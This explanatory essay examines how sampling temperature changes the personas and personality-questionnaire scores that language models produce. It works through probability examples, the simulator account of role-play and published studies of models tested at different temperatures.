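# How sampling temperature affects the personas and traits that language models express

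## Sampling temperature, personas and trait scores

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. To produce writing, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling temperature is a number that sets how strongly this choice favours the most likely pieces. At low temperatures, the output tends to be the same from one run to the next. As the temperature rises, the output varies more and eventually stops making sense.

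Readers of text sampled from a language model usually recognise a speaker in it, such as someone cheerful or devout. This implied speaker, with its traits, opinions and habits, is the text's persona. Researchers now give language models personality questionnaires, instruct them to play characters and use them in place of survey respondents. The results of all three uses come from sampled text, so the temperature may alter them, though it is less clear how. A low temperature might show a model's most probable persona or only its most probable wording, while a high one might bring out rarer personas or only errors. Which of these happens matters for the simulator account, the view that a language model is a process that can generate many speakers and is not itself any one of them.

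### The temperature formula

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the temperature-adjusted probability of a token x as

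q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where p(x) is the model's original probability for x, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Dividing all the scores by T before applying the softmax gives the same result.

Suppose that a model is continuing the sentence "At parties I usually feel" and that only three tokens are possible.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
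|---|---|---|---|
| excited | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| tired | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| invisible | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At T = 1 the exponent is 1, so the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares the probabilities to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. At T = 2 it takes the square roots of the original probabilities instead. On average, the token "invisible" appears once in 46 draws at T = 0.5 and about once in five at T = 2.

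Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. "Excited" remains the most likely word at every finite temperature, although its lead shrinks towards zero as T grows. The formula also applies to one token at a time and includes no term for whole answers or the people who might give them.

Raising the temperature makes the guest who feels invisible appear more often, but it also makes errors more likely. The three-token example doesn't show this because all three tokens are sensible. Real vocabularies are much larger, and the softmax gives every token some probability, even though grammar and meaning rule out nearly all of them in most contexts. Suppose, for example, that a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which 100 are acceptable and share 99.9% of the probability equally, while the other 49,900 share the remaining 0.1% equally. The chance of drawing an unacceptable token is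 then 0.1% at T = 1, 0.9% at T = 1.2, 7% at T = 1.5 and 41% at T = 2. If these odds stayed the same at every step, a 100-token answer would contain at least one error about 10% of the time at T = 1 and 59% of the time at T = 1.2.

Verine and colleagues analyse this effect in terms of precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible as real language, and recall, the share of real language that the output covers. In a simplified model of text, they prove that precision falls as the temperature rises. Recall commonly rises at first, peaks, and then falls below its level at T = 1. Their result concerns language in general rather than personas, but it gives a reason to doubt that more varied output must contain more kinds of speaker.

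### Greedy decoding and cut-offs

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The formula divides by T, so software that accepts T = 0 switches to greedy decoding at that value.

In theory, greedy decoding (T = 0) always gives the same answer to the same prompt. On commercial servers it often does not, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the last digits of the sum. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token then follows from a different text,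 so two runs that start the same way may end differently. A provider may also update a model between runs. Some variation at T = 0 is therefore not evidence of a second persona, and careful researchers repeat their greedy runs to measure it.

Many studies vary the temperature while leaving top-p or top-k sampling on. With top-p, or nucleus sampling, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Top-k instead limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

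These cut-offs interact with temperature. In the party example, a top-p threshold of 0.85 removes "invisible" at T = 1, because the other two tokens already reach 0.90. At T = 2 they reach only 0.81, so "invisible" comes back (if the software applies the temperature first, as is common). France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, varied the temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 and held top-p at its default, because changing both makes it harder to tell which one caused a difference. The design is sensible, but its results reflect the temperature combined with whatever cut-off each provider applies. Claude Opus 4.1 similarly does not accept a temperature and a top-p value in the same request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025).

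### Base models, post-trained models and their personas

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Verine and colleagues explain that the usual training objective is equivalent to minimising a standard measure of distance between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of the text. Sampling at T = 1 leaves these probabilities unadjusted, so a base model's output at that temperature follows its estimate of how often people's writing continues in each way. A base model given the first half of an angry letter will probably write an angry second half.

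Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using instructions, example conversations and rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. The model's probabilities then reflect what the developer rewarded as well as what people write, so sampling at T = 1 no longer reproduces human frequencies. Post-training can also cause mode collapse, in which a model puts most of its probability on a few answers even when many would be reasonable. At the same temperature, one model's answers may therefore vary much more than another's.

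A model's default persona is the one it shows when the prompt assigns none. For a post-trained model, this is usually the helpful assistant its developer intended. An assigned persona is one that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a pirate. If a model scores high on agreeableness with no assigned persona, the score describes its default persona. If it scores high while answering as the retired nurse, the score describes how the model portrays retired nurses, though the default persona may still affect the score.

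### How a questionnaire produces a trait score

Most personality studies of language models use the Big Five, a scheme from psychology that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model completes a questionnaire by rating short statements, called items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each item counts towards one trait, and the trait score is the average or sum of the ratings for its items.

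Agreeing with some items, such as "I don't talk a lot" for extraversion, indicates a low level of the trait. The researcher reverse-scores these items by subtracting each answer from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4.

| Extraversion item | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | 4 | 4 |
| I feel comfortable around people | 5 | 5 |
| I don't talk a lot (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
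| I keep in the background (reversed) | 1 | 5 |

The average is 4.5, a markedly extraverted score. Without the reversal it would be 3.0. Reversed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. Someone who answers 4 to all four items gets 4, 4, 2 and 2 after scoring, which averages 3.0. But a middling score can come from a moderate character, indiscriminate agreement or random answers, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

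Temperature makes this difficulty worse. Suppose that a model gives the answers 1 to 5 to an item the probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20. Greedy decoding always returns 4. The average over many draws is 3.96 at T = 0.5, 3.78 at T = 1 and 3.51 at T = 2, and it approaches 3 as the five answers become equally likely. These averages would look like a personality growing more moderate, although the model's original probabilities have not changed. The formula predicts a shift towards the middle of the scale at high temperature for any strong trait, high or low, even without a change of persona.

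The effect of temperature also depends on the form of the answer. When a model answers with a single digit, an error can occur only once, and researchers can discard any reply that is not a number from 1 to 5. In a written answer of several hundred tokens, an error can occur at any token, and the model then continues from text that includes it.

### Three meanings of consistency

Authors use the word "consistency" for at least three properties, and temperature does not affect them equally.

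The simplest kind of consistency is repetition, where the same model gives the same answer when given the same prompt again. Lowering the temperature increases this kind of consistency almost by definition, so a finding that answers are more stable at T = 0 is evidence about the sampler and provides little information about character.

A model may also show the same traits across different questions. For example, a person who calls herself talkative should not also call herself quiet. Greedy decoding does not ensure this consistency, because a model can agree with both statements on every run. Psychologists often measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how closely answers to a trait's items vary together across respondents. If a researcher treats repeated greedy runs as respondents, the answers may not vary at all, which leaves alpha undefined.

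A persona should also last through a conversation. A character who is gruff at the start should still be gruff thirty turns later, unless something in the story has changed him. Each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so an unusual word sampled early can change what follows. The accumulated text can also keep a persona stable. Repeating a questionnaire in fresh sessions doesn't measure either effect.

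In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that models can give stable but inaccurate answers. They assigned European American, Mexican and Chilean personas to six models and asked how strongly each persona would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. They ran every prompt 190 times at the default temperature, which produced 164,160 answers. The answers varied so little that the statistical test from the original study of human participants did not work. The European Americans in the human study expressed emotions that assert independence, such as pride, more than emotions that bind people together, such as friendly feelings, but all six models reversed this pattern. The researchers also scored each model's agreement with the human findings on a scale from −9 to +9. When they changed the temperature, one model gained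 a point, two did not change, and three lost between one and three points.

### Which current models accept a temperature setting

Much of the research on temperature and personality relies on models whose temperature users can set, but the newest commercial models increasingly restrict this setting. The restriction arrived with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and supported only the default value of 1.

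OpenAI has kept to this policy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). More generally, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers must remove both settings unless they turn reasoning off by setting the effort level to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Temperature experiments are therefore still possible on the first three models, but only with reasoning off. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released on 17 November 2026 according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases.

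Anthropic has also begun to restrict sampling settings. Developers who switch to Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, must leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, can also return an error when a request includes them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since Anthropic warns that its text may lack a watermark when a user sets a non-default value.

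OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7. This is worse than an error message, which would at least alert the researcher. Researchers using the service could compare T = 0 with T = 1, find no difference, and report that the model's personality is remarkably stable, when they had sampled twice at the same setting.

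Researchers could once get around such limits by requesting the token probabilities and applying the formula themselves, but GPT-6 Astra does not provide those either. With the most restricted models, researchers can only repeat a prompt many times at the default setting and measure how much the responses vary. To compare temperatures, they have to use older commercial models, the few current ones that still allow the setting, or models with public weights that they can run on their own machines.

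## What temperature would do to a mixture of personas

If a language model can generate many speakers, each with some probability, then changing the temperature should change how often each one appears. Probability theory shows how, and the results don't support the intuition that a low temperature shows the model's main persona while a high one brings out the others.

### The simulator account

The simulator account takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022. Writing about GPT-3 and similar base models, janus distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from its simulacra (the characters and other things that appear in the text it generates). The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. When a student gets an exam question wrong, nobody blames the laws of physics, because another student under the same laws may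 get it right. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 reflects the character that the prompt has set up, and a different prompt might produce a character who knows the answer.

The essay bases this view on the training of base models, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The opening of a text rarely shows who wrote it, so the model does best by dividing its probability among the continuations that different writers might produce. A simulation is then ordinary text generation, one token at a time. As the model's predictions improve, the texts it generates at T = 1 become harder to distinguish statistically from the training data.

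Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a character before the scene begins. They argue that at any point in a conversation, the model maintains a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Each new line makes some of these characters less likely. The researchers take no position on whether the network contains a separate representation of each character.

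Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure, so strictly speaking, changing the temperature produces a different simulator. They also deny that a base model has a "true authentic voice", so in their view the text from greedy decoding is no more the model's real voice than any other sample. They confine their argument to base models and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning. Critics dispute how much the comparison explains, but it is precise enough to yield predictions about temperature.

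### A game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate superposition with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that the chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start, as a human player would. It generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and every answer reduces the set of objects still possible.

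They propose a test in which the person gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the chatbot's reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all of its earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

The test depends on the temperature. Suppose only an otter, a beaver and a seal still fit, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two regenerated replies name the same animal 38% of the time at T = 1 and 50% of the time at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot names the otter every time, as it would if it had chosen the otter before the first question. Getting the same persona on every greedy run is therefore no evidence that the model settled on it in advance.

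A chatbot can commit to an object by writing down its name. Shanahan and colleagues note that it could do this in an internal monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models could do it in their intermediate steps. Regenerating only the final reply would then return the same object, while restarting the game might produce another.

The researchers also suggest using regeneration to sort false statements into types. If a model's training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, its regenerated answers will keep naming France as the champions, whereas made-up answers will vary. The same caution about temperature applies, because at a low enough temperature even a made-up answer will stay the same.

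### The model as a weighted mixture

To calculate the effect of temperature, we can write the model's probability for the next token x, given the text so far c, as a weighted average over personas:

p(x | c) = Σ w_k(c) · p_k(x | c)

Here w_k(c), the weight of persona k, is the probability that the text so far, c, comes from that persona, and p_k(x | c) is the probability that this persona would continue with x. The weights add up to 1. The modal persona is the one with the largest weight.

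Once the software has sampled a token, the weights change according to Bayes' rule:

w_k(c, x) = w_k(c) · p_k(x | c) / p(x | c)

A persona gains weight if it was more likely than average to produce the sampled token. If every persona would have begun with "I", sampling "I" doesn't change the weights.

At T = 1, sampling from this mixture one token at a time gives the same distribution of texts as choosing a persona at random according to the weights and letting it write the whole text. A single game of twenty questions therefore can't show whether the chatbot chose an object at the start, so the test requires regenerating a reply.

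Temperature appears in neither formula. It affects which token the software draws, but the model then processes that token like any other text, with no record of the temperature. If a high temperature produces a bizarre word, the model treats it as evidence about the writer and gives more weight to personas who might use it. A single unlikely draw can therefore change the persona for the rest of the conversation, even if the software samples every later token at T = 1.

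### How a low temperature can favour the less likely persona

Suppose that someone asks a model "How was your weekend?" and that only two personas are possible. An enthusiast has a weight of 0.6 and answers "Amazing", "Brilliant" or "Fantastic" with equal probability. A grumbler has a weight of 0.4 and always answers "Awful". (These numbers, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.)

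The enthusiast is the most likely persona, but each of the enthusiast's words has a probability of only 0.2, while the grumbler's "Awful" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word, so the output always comes from the grumbler.

| Persona | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 43% | 60% | 68% |
| Grumbler | 57% | 40% | 32% |

At T = 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities. The enthusiast's three words get 0.04 each, or 0.12 in total, and "Awful" gets 0.16. The grumbler's share is therefore 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. The grumbler's share is more than half at any temperature below about 0.63. At T = 2, the formula takes square roots, and the enthusiast's share rises above its original 60%.

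This pattern follows from a general rule. If no two personas share a word, and persona k spreads its probability evenly over n_k words, then its share of the output is proportional to

w_k^(1/T) · n_k^(1 − 1/T)

At T = 1 the second factor equals 1, so only the weight matters. Below T = 1 its exponent is negative, so having more ways to say the same thing lowers a persona's share. Above T = 1 the exponent is positive, so having more ways raises it. As T grows without limit, the weights stop mattering and each persona's share approaches its fraction of the available words, which is 75% for the enthusiast.

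A low temperature therefore favours personas that are both likely and repetitive. This could affect trait scores if some traits go with more predictable wording than others. At T = 0.5, a persona that answers every question with the same polite formula would have an advantage over a more common but more inventive one, and a researcher might mistake this effect of temperature for a general tendency of the model to be polite.

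Small changes in wording can reverse the result. Suppose the enthusiast now answers "It was amazing", "It was brilliant" or "It was fantastic", again with equal probability, while the grumbler still says "Awful". The first word is now "It", with a probability of 0.6, or "Awful", with 0.4. Greedy decoding now produces one of the enthusiast's answers. The grumbler's share is 31% instead of 57% at T = 0.5, and 45% instead of 32% at T = 2. The personas and their weights are unchanged, but the enthusiast's answers now differ at the third word rather than the first.

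### Temperature applied to whole texts

The wording matters because software applies the temperature to one token at a time. It could in principle apply the temperature to complete texts, by raising the probability of each possible text to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results over all possible texts. "It was amazing" would then count as one answer with a probability of 0.2, just as "Amazing" did, and the grumbler's share at T = 0.5 would be 57% with either wording.

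In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) describe the usual method of applying temperature to each token separately as myopic. In their example, a model chooses among the actions "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 0.3, and gives irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature to reduce irrelevant answers also makes "close door" less likely, because the usual method combines the probabilities of the two actions that begin with "tap" at the first token. Applying the temperature to whole texts removes the irrelevant answers and leaves each action with a third of the probability.

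Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, express the difference as the order of two operations. Writing α for 1/T, they show that sharpening whole texts gives each token a weight equal to the sum of its possible continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. Token-by-token temperature adds up the continuations first and then raises the total to the power α. For the word "It" at T = 0.5, where α is 2, the calculations are:

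- whole texts: 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12
- token by token: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36

"Awful" gets 0.16 either way because it has only one continuation. "Awful" is therefore more likely than "It" when the temperature applies to whole texts, but less likely when it applies token by token.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof that the discrepancy comes from the division that makes probabilities add up to 1. The token-by-token method divides at every step, by a sum that depends on the text so far. In the weekend example at T = 0.5, it divides the squared probability of "Awful" by 0.52. It divides the squared probability of "It was amazing" by 0.52 and then by 0.33, which makes the enthusiast's answer more likely. The whole-text method divides every answer's squared probability by the same number, 0.28.

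Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* that multiplying each token's weight by a correction factor turns the token-by-token method into the whole-text method. To get a token's factor, raise the probability of each possible continuation after it to the power 1/T, then add up the results. At T = 0.5, the factor equals the chance that two independent continuations would match word for word. That chance is one third for "It" and 1 for "Awful", so the correction reduces the weight of "It" from 0.36 to 0.12. Nothing follows the last token of a text, so the two methods agree there.

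Ji and colleagues describe the factor as reflecting the quality of the text to come. That makes sense in mathematics if likely solutions tend to be correct, but with personas the factor gives more weight to speakers whose words are easy to predict. Applying the temperature to whole texts would therefore remove the arbitrary effect of where answers branch, but it wouldn't select the modal persona. In the weekend example it selects the grumbler, however the enthusiast phrases the answer.

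Whole-text sampling also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point and using the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. According to Ji and colleagues, this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a set of mathematics problems. They instead estimate the correction factor by writing several trial continuations for each promising token. Commercial providers' temperature setting works token by token, so studies that use it can't avoid the effects of wording.

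### The likeliest word, the likeliest answer and the modal persona

One persona can be the most likely overall, while a second produces the most likely first word and a third produces the most likely complete answer. Suppose the weekend question has three possible respondents. A storyteller has four favourite opening words, each leading to one answer. A complainer always begins with "Honestly" and then gives one of five equally likely answers. A man of few words says only "Fine".

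| Persona | Weight | Probability of likeliest first word | Probability of likeliest complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complainer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Man of few words | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding produces the complainer, because the most likely first word is his. Lowering a whole-text temperature towards zero produces the man of few words, because the most likely complete answer is his. Neither method produces the storyteller, even though he is the most probable persona.

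To find the modal persona, a researcher has to sample many answers at T = 1, sort them by speaker and count them, which is much more work than one greedy run. Separating a weight of 0.40 from one of 0.35 by more than two standard errors takes about 1,200 answers. The researcher also needs a reliable way to recognise each speaker, and a short answer such as "Fine" may not contain enough information to do so.

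### Rare personas and nonsense at high temperature

High temperatures raise a different problem. Suppose a model's main persona always answers a question with one particular token, which has probability 0.989, and a rare persona always answers with another, which has probability 0.01. The remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that make no sense in this position.

| Output | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
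|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main persona | 98.9% | 96.1% | 70.5% | 12.2% |
| Rare persona | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 1.9% | 26.2% | 86.6% |

As temperature rises, the rare persona's share more than triples, peaks at about 3.3% near T = 1.5, and then falls. At that peak, nonsense appears about eight times as often as the rare persona. Verine and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in recall.

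If a researcher discards the nonsense, the rare persona's share of the remaining answers still rises with temperature, from 1% at T = 1 to 4.5% at T = 1.5 and 9.1% at T = 2. Questionnaires with fixed answers make this filtering easy, and a top-k cut-off has a similar effect. If the software samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at T = 2, nonsense falls to 0.5% and the rare persona again reaches 9.1%. A top-p threshold of 0.9 hardly helps if the software applies the temperature first, because the two sensible tokens then make up only 13% of the probability and most of what the threshold keeps is nonsense. Two studies that both report T = 2 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether high temperatures reveal rare personas.

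Raising the temperature does more damage to longer answers, because the rare persona needs only one unlikely draw to appear, while nonsense can appear at any token. If the chance of nonsense at each token of a 50-token answer is the same as in the table, the probability of getting an answer from the rare persona with no nonsense is 0.95% at T = 1 and 0.83% at T = 1.2. In this example, raising the temperature to 1.2 produces more clean answers from the rare persona only if they are shorter than about 42 tokens. Real models can sometimes recover from a stray token, so the calculation may overstate the damage.

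Verine and colleagues conclude that developers who want varied output should train models to cover more of the range of real language. Users can then lower the temperature to reduce errors. In a mixture of personas, changing the prompt is a simpler way to bring out a rare persona. A prompt that describes the persona can raise its weight directly without making nonsense tokens more likely.

### Predictions for the evidence to test

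If the mixture describes real models well, the persona that appears under greedy decoding will sometimes differ from the one that appears most often at T = 1. The direction of the change should also depend on the form of the answer. Lowering the temperature might make the same model seem gloomier when it answers in single words but more cheerful when it answers in sentences. If a low temperature simply selected the model's most probable persona, the form of the answer should make little difference.

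Moderate changes in temperature should have little effect when the prompt or post-training has already given one persona nearly all the weight. In the example with the rare persona, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 adds about one rare answer per hundred. A researcher who draws 20 answers at each temperature has an 82% chance of seeing no rare answer at T = 1 and a 66% chance at T = 1.2. Small studies will therefore often find that personality is stable, even if temperature affects the mixture. At higher temperatures, studies that don't filter the output should find that errors increase faster than new personas appear.

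It is harder to tell whether a model contains several personas at all. Suppose it agrees with "I talk a lot" in 56% of conversations. It could be a mixture of extraverts and introverts, or it could have one persona that answers inconsistently. We can't tell which from the probabilities for a single question, because many different mixtures give the same distribution.

Asking a second question in the same conversation can help. Suppose the model is a mixture with a weight of 0.6 on an extravert, who agrees with each extraverted statement 80% of the time, and 0.4 on an introvert, who agrees 20% of the time. The model then agrees with the first statement 56% of the time. If it agrees, the extravert's weight rises to 0.86, so the model becomes more likely to agree with the next statement. In separate conversations, the first answer can't influence the second.

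| Chance of the same answer to both questions | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, same conversation | 82% | 68% | 59% |
| Mixture, separate conversations | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| One inconsistent persona, either way | 53% | 51% | 50% |

At T = 1, the mixture gives matching answers 68% of the time within a conversation but 51% across conversations. A single inconsistent persona shows no such gap. The gap narrows from 29 percentage points at T = 0.5 to 9 at T = 2, so in this example a higher temperature makes the extravert and the introvert harder to tell apart, even though it produces no nonsense. Greedy decoding doesn't distinguish them either, because it always produces agreement with both statements in every row.

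A gap within conversations would not prove that the model is a mixture, since the model might be copying its earlier answers. Researchers can check for copying with reversed items, because a model that copies will keep agreeing, while a simulated extravert will usually disagree.

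## Personality questionnaires given to models without an assigned persona

The simplest test of these predictions is to give a model with no assigned persona the same personality questionnaire at several temperatures. Some researchers who have done this report that trait scores rise or fall with temperature, while others report no significant effect. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, so the scores may not apply to current assistants, although the measurement problems probably still do.

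### How a score can move without a change of persona

A high enough temperature pulls the average answer towards the middle of a rating scale (see section 1), but how the average moves there depends on the item. The table shows the average answer to two invented items whose underlying probabilities stay fixed.

| Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
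| 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.60, 0.20 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.37 |

The first item's score moves towards the middle almost as soon as the temperature starts to rise. The second item's score starts in the middle, moves away as the temperature rises to 1, and returns at higher temperatures. A study that stops at T = 1 may therefore find scores moving either towards the middle or away from it.

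Many researchers put each item in its own prompt and ask for a single digit. The probabilities at T = 1 then determine the average answer at every other temperature, so a temperature sweep adds no information about the persona beyond those probabilities. Temperature can change the persona during a questionnaire only if several answers share a prompt, because an unusual early answer can then influence later ones.

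### Shifts between T = 0 and T = 1

In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) tested DaVinci, the most capable GPT-3 model then available, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. They used a 60-item version of HEXACO, a personality questionnaire that measures honesty-humility and five other traits, and a 21-item questionnaire about values. They prompted the model with each item separately and collected 100 answers per item at every temperature except 0, where they assumed one was enough.

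Nine of the ten value scores fell as the temperature rose. The score for power dropped from 6.00, the top of the scale, at T = 0.1 to 4.57 at T = 1, and the score for security dropped from 6.00 to 5.58. All the scores were above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the falls are consistent with higher temperatures flattening the answer probabilities, which pulls scores toward the midpoint.

The personality scores moved less, and four of the six moved away from the midpoint of 3. Agreeableness rose the most, from 3.10 at T = 0.1 to 3.28 at T = 1, which is about a third of the standard deviation in the human samples that Miotto and colleagues cite. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness each rose by 0.09 to 0.15 points. These rises are explained by a gap between the most likely answer and the average answer, as in the second row of the table, and not by a pull towards the midpoint. Since each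 item had its own prompt, the rises are not evidence of a new persona.

Temperature can't explain one jump in the values data, where the importance of achievement scored 5.0 at T = 0 and exactly 6.0 in all 100 repetitions at T = 0.1. If the greedy answers were the most likely ones, they should have dominated at T = 0.1 too. Stimulation and power show the same one-point jump, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the scoring or the model version. Whether tradition rises or falls with temperature depends on the baseline. Its score falls from 5.54 at T = 0.1 to 4.89 at T = 1, but both are higher than its score of 4.0 at T = 0.

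The researchers also asked the model for its age and gender. At T = 0 it answered that it was 33 and female. At T = 1 its average age was 26, with answers ranging from 13 to 75, and 60% of the gender answers were female. The two questions had separate prompts, and nothing ensured that the same persona answered both, so the T = 0 answers don't establish that the model's main persona is a 33-year-old woman.

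In *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024) put each questionnaire into a single prompt, so a persona could carry over from one answer to the next. They tested GPT-4 at T = 0, 0.5 and 1 and aimed for five completed questionnaires at each temperature. Narcissism rose from 2.83 to 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 9, and psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people, also rose slightly. All three stayed well below the midpoint of 5, so flatter probabilities are enough to explain the increases.

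The sexism scores are harder to explain this way. On a scale from 0 to 5, with a midpoint of 2.5, the average rose from 2.22 at T = 0 to 2.57 and then 3.12 as temperature increased. Barua and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature may weaken the effect of training against socially undesirable answers, but they stress that they have no evidence for this. They also argue that if the extra variation were only noise, it should not change the average.

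That argument fails for a rating scale because the scale has ends. If the most likely answer is 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, random departures can go further above it than below, so the average rises. Passing the midpoint would need a further explanation, such as a gap between the most likely answers and the average ones. But with at most five questionnaires at T = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.77, the score is less than two standard errors above the midpoint, so it may not have passed the midpoint.

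Two other groups concluded that temperature made little difference. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 44-item Big Five questionnaire ten times at each of T = 0, 0.01 and 0.8. Neuroticism changed the most, falling from 2.29 at T = 0 to 2.09 at T = 0.8, but this is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. No other trait varied by more than 0.16 points across the three temperatures.

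*RealBehavior* (2023) tested three successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, on two Big Five questionnaires of 100 and 120 items at five temperatures from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of each trait score across temperatures was between 0.02 and 0.14 points. By comparison, agreeableness on the 120-item questionnaire rose from 2.66 in text-davinci-001 to 4.20 in text-davinci-003.

Their method probably understates the effect of temperature. At each temperature above 0, they asked every item four times and kept the most common answer. Voting favours the most likely answer, just as a lower temperature does. In the first row of the table above, a single draw at T = 1 returns 4 60% of the time, while a vote of four returns it about 76% of the time if ties are broken at random. The study is stronger evidence that temperature rarely changes the most common answer than that it leaves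 the distribution of answers unchanged.

The largest or most puzzling shifts in these studies compare as follows.

| Score | Lower temperature | Higher temperature | Midpoint | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, importance of power | 6.00 (T = 0.1) | 4.57 (T = 1) | 3.5 | Towards |
| GPT-3, agreeableness | 3.10 (T = 0.1) | 3.28 (T = 1) | 3 | Away |
| GPT-4, narcissism | 2.83 (T = 0) | 3.85 (T = 1) | 5 | Towards |
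| GPT-4, sexism | 2.22 (T = 0) | 3.12 (T = 1) | 2.5 | Past it |
| GPT-4, anxiety | 30.25 (T = 0) | 22.38 (T = 1) | 31.5 | Away |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, neuroticism | 2.29 (T = 0) | 2.09 (T = 0.8) | 3 | Away |

The pull towards the midpoint explains the two largest rating-scale shifts relative to scale length, except perhaps for sexism. The anxiety questionnaire has 21 items scored from 0 to 3, so someone who answered at random would average 31.5 and appear moderately anxious. Barua and colleagues describe the model's similar score of 30.25 as moderate anxiety and wonder why a model trained on ordinary text would be anxious.

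### A possible rare persona

One result in Barua and colleagues' data does look like a rare persona. On a depression questionnaire with 21 items scored from 0 to 3, GPT-4 almost always scored 11 or less, which counts as normal or mildly low mood, but one run at T = 1 scored 53, which counts as extreme depression.

Random answers can't plausibly explain the score of 53. They would average 31.5 with a standard deviation of about 5, so 53 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The answers averaged about 2.5 per item, so they must have leaned fairly consistently towards the depressed end. A mixture of personas would produce this pattern if an early gloomy answer gave more weight to a depressed persona, which then shaped the remaining answers. Barua and colleagues similarly suggest that the run may have followed training texts that reflected depression.

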